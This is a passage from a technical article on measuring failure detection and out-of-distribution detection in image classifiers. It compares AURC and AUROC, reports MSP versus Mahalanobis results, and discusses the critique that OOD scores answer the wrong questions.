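Now suppose a method changes the classifier, and the new classifier also mislabels the sharp cat, giving it a score of 0.30. Every correct prediction now scores higher than every wrong one, so the AUROC for failures rises from 83% to 100%. But the AURC gets worse, from 0.197 to 0.287, because the extra error raises it by more than the better ranking lowers it.

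Jaeger and colleagues found a real case of this on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ConfidNet, which trains an extra output to estimate the probability of the true class, had a better AUROC for detecting failures than the MSP averaged over 50 passes with some units randomly switched off. But switching units off also made the classifier more accurate, and the averaged MSP had the better (lower) AURC.

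Post-hoc scores usually avoid this problem because they share one classifier and therefore the same errors. ReAct can be an exception because it caps the features, which may change the predictions. Averly and Chao left it out for that reason. The AURC also depends on how many outliers the test contains, because every image of a new class counts as an error. Like AUPR, it is comparable only between scores tested on the same mixture of images. For a user who knows what share of inputs a person can check, the risk at the corresponding coverage is more useful than the whole area.

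### Which score finds the most errors?

Jaeger and colleagues used the AURC to compare scores from several research fields on six ID datasets. No score beat the MSP, or its averaged version, across the whole range of shifts. These are results for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100, multiplied by 1,000:

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-100 | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 69.0 | 83.4 |
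| Unseen kinds within known groups | 70.0 | 158 |
| CIFAR-10 as new classes | 238 | 219 |
| TinyImageNet as new classes | 255 | 222 |
| SVHN as new classes | 456 | 470 |

The MSP is better whenever the images belong to known classes or groups, and the Mahalanobis score is better on two of the three sets of new classes. For the rows with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues removed the misclassified CIFAR-100 images, so these rows measure only how well each score separates new classes from correct predictions. Other new-class tests could also remove misclassified images.

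They also found that rounding can put the MSP at a disadvantage. When a network is very confident, many of its top probabilities round to exactly 1, so the MSP can't rank those images against each other. On a ViT trained on CIFAR-10, the MSP's AUROC for detecting failures was 85.9% with the usual 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit numbers. This gap is larger than most differences between scores in this field, so some published comparisons on accurate transformers may have underrated the MSP.

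The MSP isn't always best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors over 54 combinations of data and network, some with brightened, blurred or deliberately manipulated images. Adding ReAct to the MSP or the energy score helped more clearly for detecting errors than for detecting OOD images. The monitors also compared differently on the two tasks, so a ranking from an OOD test was a poor guide to which monitor would find the most errors.

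### When new classes matter in themselves

Someone who wants to improve a classifier, rather than only avoid its mistakes, may need to know which images belong to new classes. Yang and colleagues mention data collection and continual learning, in which a system keeps adding classes after its initial training. A wildlife classifier needs a new class if the camera photographs an unknown species, but if the classifier mistakes a fox for a dog in poor light, it needs more pictures of foxes in poor light. A failure detector should flag both photographs, but its score doesn't distinguish them.

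In the example with 10,000 inputs, even a perfect failure detector would flag 694 images, only 100 of them from new classes. A biologist looking for new species would have to check about seven images for each one that shows a new species. A perfect new-class detector would be far more useful to the biologist because it would flag only those 100 images. But it would miss the other 594 errors, which makes it far less useful to someone who publishes the classifier's counts of known species.

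The failure target is also harder to standardise. An airplane is always new to a classifier of cats and dogs, but a blurred dog should be flagged only if the network misclassifies it, which can change each time someone retrains the network. A benchmark therefore can't supply fixed failure labels, and two networks tested on the same images have different sets of images to detect.

### Do the scores answer the wrong question?

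Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that the scores don't measure whether an image comes from a different distribution. Scores based on the logits measure whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose, and scores based on the features measure whether an image's features are far from those of the training images. Li and colleagues also argue that a classifier trained only on known classes has no reason to learn what distinguishes images from a different distribution.

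In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, then tested on dogs. Distinguishing cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require features that separate cats from dogs, and the model's features for the two animals overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Li and colleagues' main experiment measures how much of the error comes from such missing information. They trained a linear classifier on the features of four ImageNet classifiers to separate ID images from outliers, using labelled examples of both, which no real detector has. The linear classifier still couldn't fully separate ImageNet from *ImageNet-OOD*, and they call the remaining error irreducible.

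They attribute another part of the error to irrelevant features. When they reduced the features to between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that worked best for each outlier dataset, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But on a small vision transformer, the directions that suited *ImageNet-OOD* made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The features often contained the information needed to detect the outliers, but choosing the right directions required knowing the outliers in advance.

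The logits have different problems. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so a classifier's uncertainty about them is reasonable even though they are ID. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from *ImageNet-OOD* with AUROCs of only about 60%. A classifier can also be confident about an image from a new class.

Larger models reduce these errors but don't remove them. With DINOv2's largest network, which was trained on a very large collection of images, the linear classifier's AUROC on *ImageNet-OOD* was still more than five points below perfect. Training a network with an extra class for "anything else" didn't help much either. One network was trained on keyboards, porcupines and an extra class made up of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice.

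Li and colleagues also argue that a perfect model of the ID data wouldn't solve the problem. By Bayes' rule, whether an input x is OOD depends on the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID),

and a model of the ID data supplies only the denominator. In their example, ID values follow a normal distribution around 0 and outliers follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Using the true ID density as the score gives an AUROC of 85.5%, because it treats −2 as just as suspicious as 2. Treating higher values as more suspicious gives 92.1%.

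The same example also supports using the density. If the outliers lay around −2 instead, the rule that flags high values would fall to 7.9%, while the density would stay at 85.5%. Someone who doesn't know where the outliers will lie may reasonably prefer the density, which isn't the best score in either case but works in both. Like the impossibility theorems, the argument shows that a detector needs assumptions about the outliers, but not that the scores are useless.

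The word "irreducible" is also too strong for the main experiment. A linear classifier can only separate the features with a flat boundary, whereas Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores can produce curved ones. The linear classifier's error is a good indication of what the features lack, but another feature-based score could have a lower error.

The choice of target also affects how some of the evidence should be read. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the 95% threshold, detectors using logit-based scores accepted more than 95% of the examples from SNLI, a different dataset, which Li and colleagues count as a failure. But SNLI has the same task and the same three answers, so accepting its examples is correct under full-spectrum evaluation. Under failure detection, it is correct whenever the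 model's answer is right. The target also matters for the photographs with several objects. A classifier that is unsure about them is more likely to be wrong, so a low score is a fault in an OOD detector but often useful in a failure detector. The dogs that look like cats to the network are a problem for all three targets.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) finds a similar gap between detectors and a classifier that has seen the outliers, and calls its results complementary to those of Li and colleagues. But it traces one very poor result to the benchmark, which included a training class among the outliers. Correcting this error raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%, so an evaluator who gets a result worse than guessing should check the outlier labels before blaming the score.
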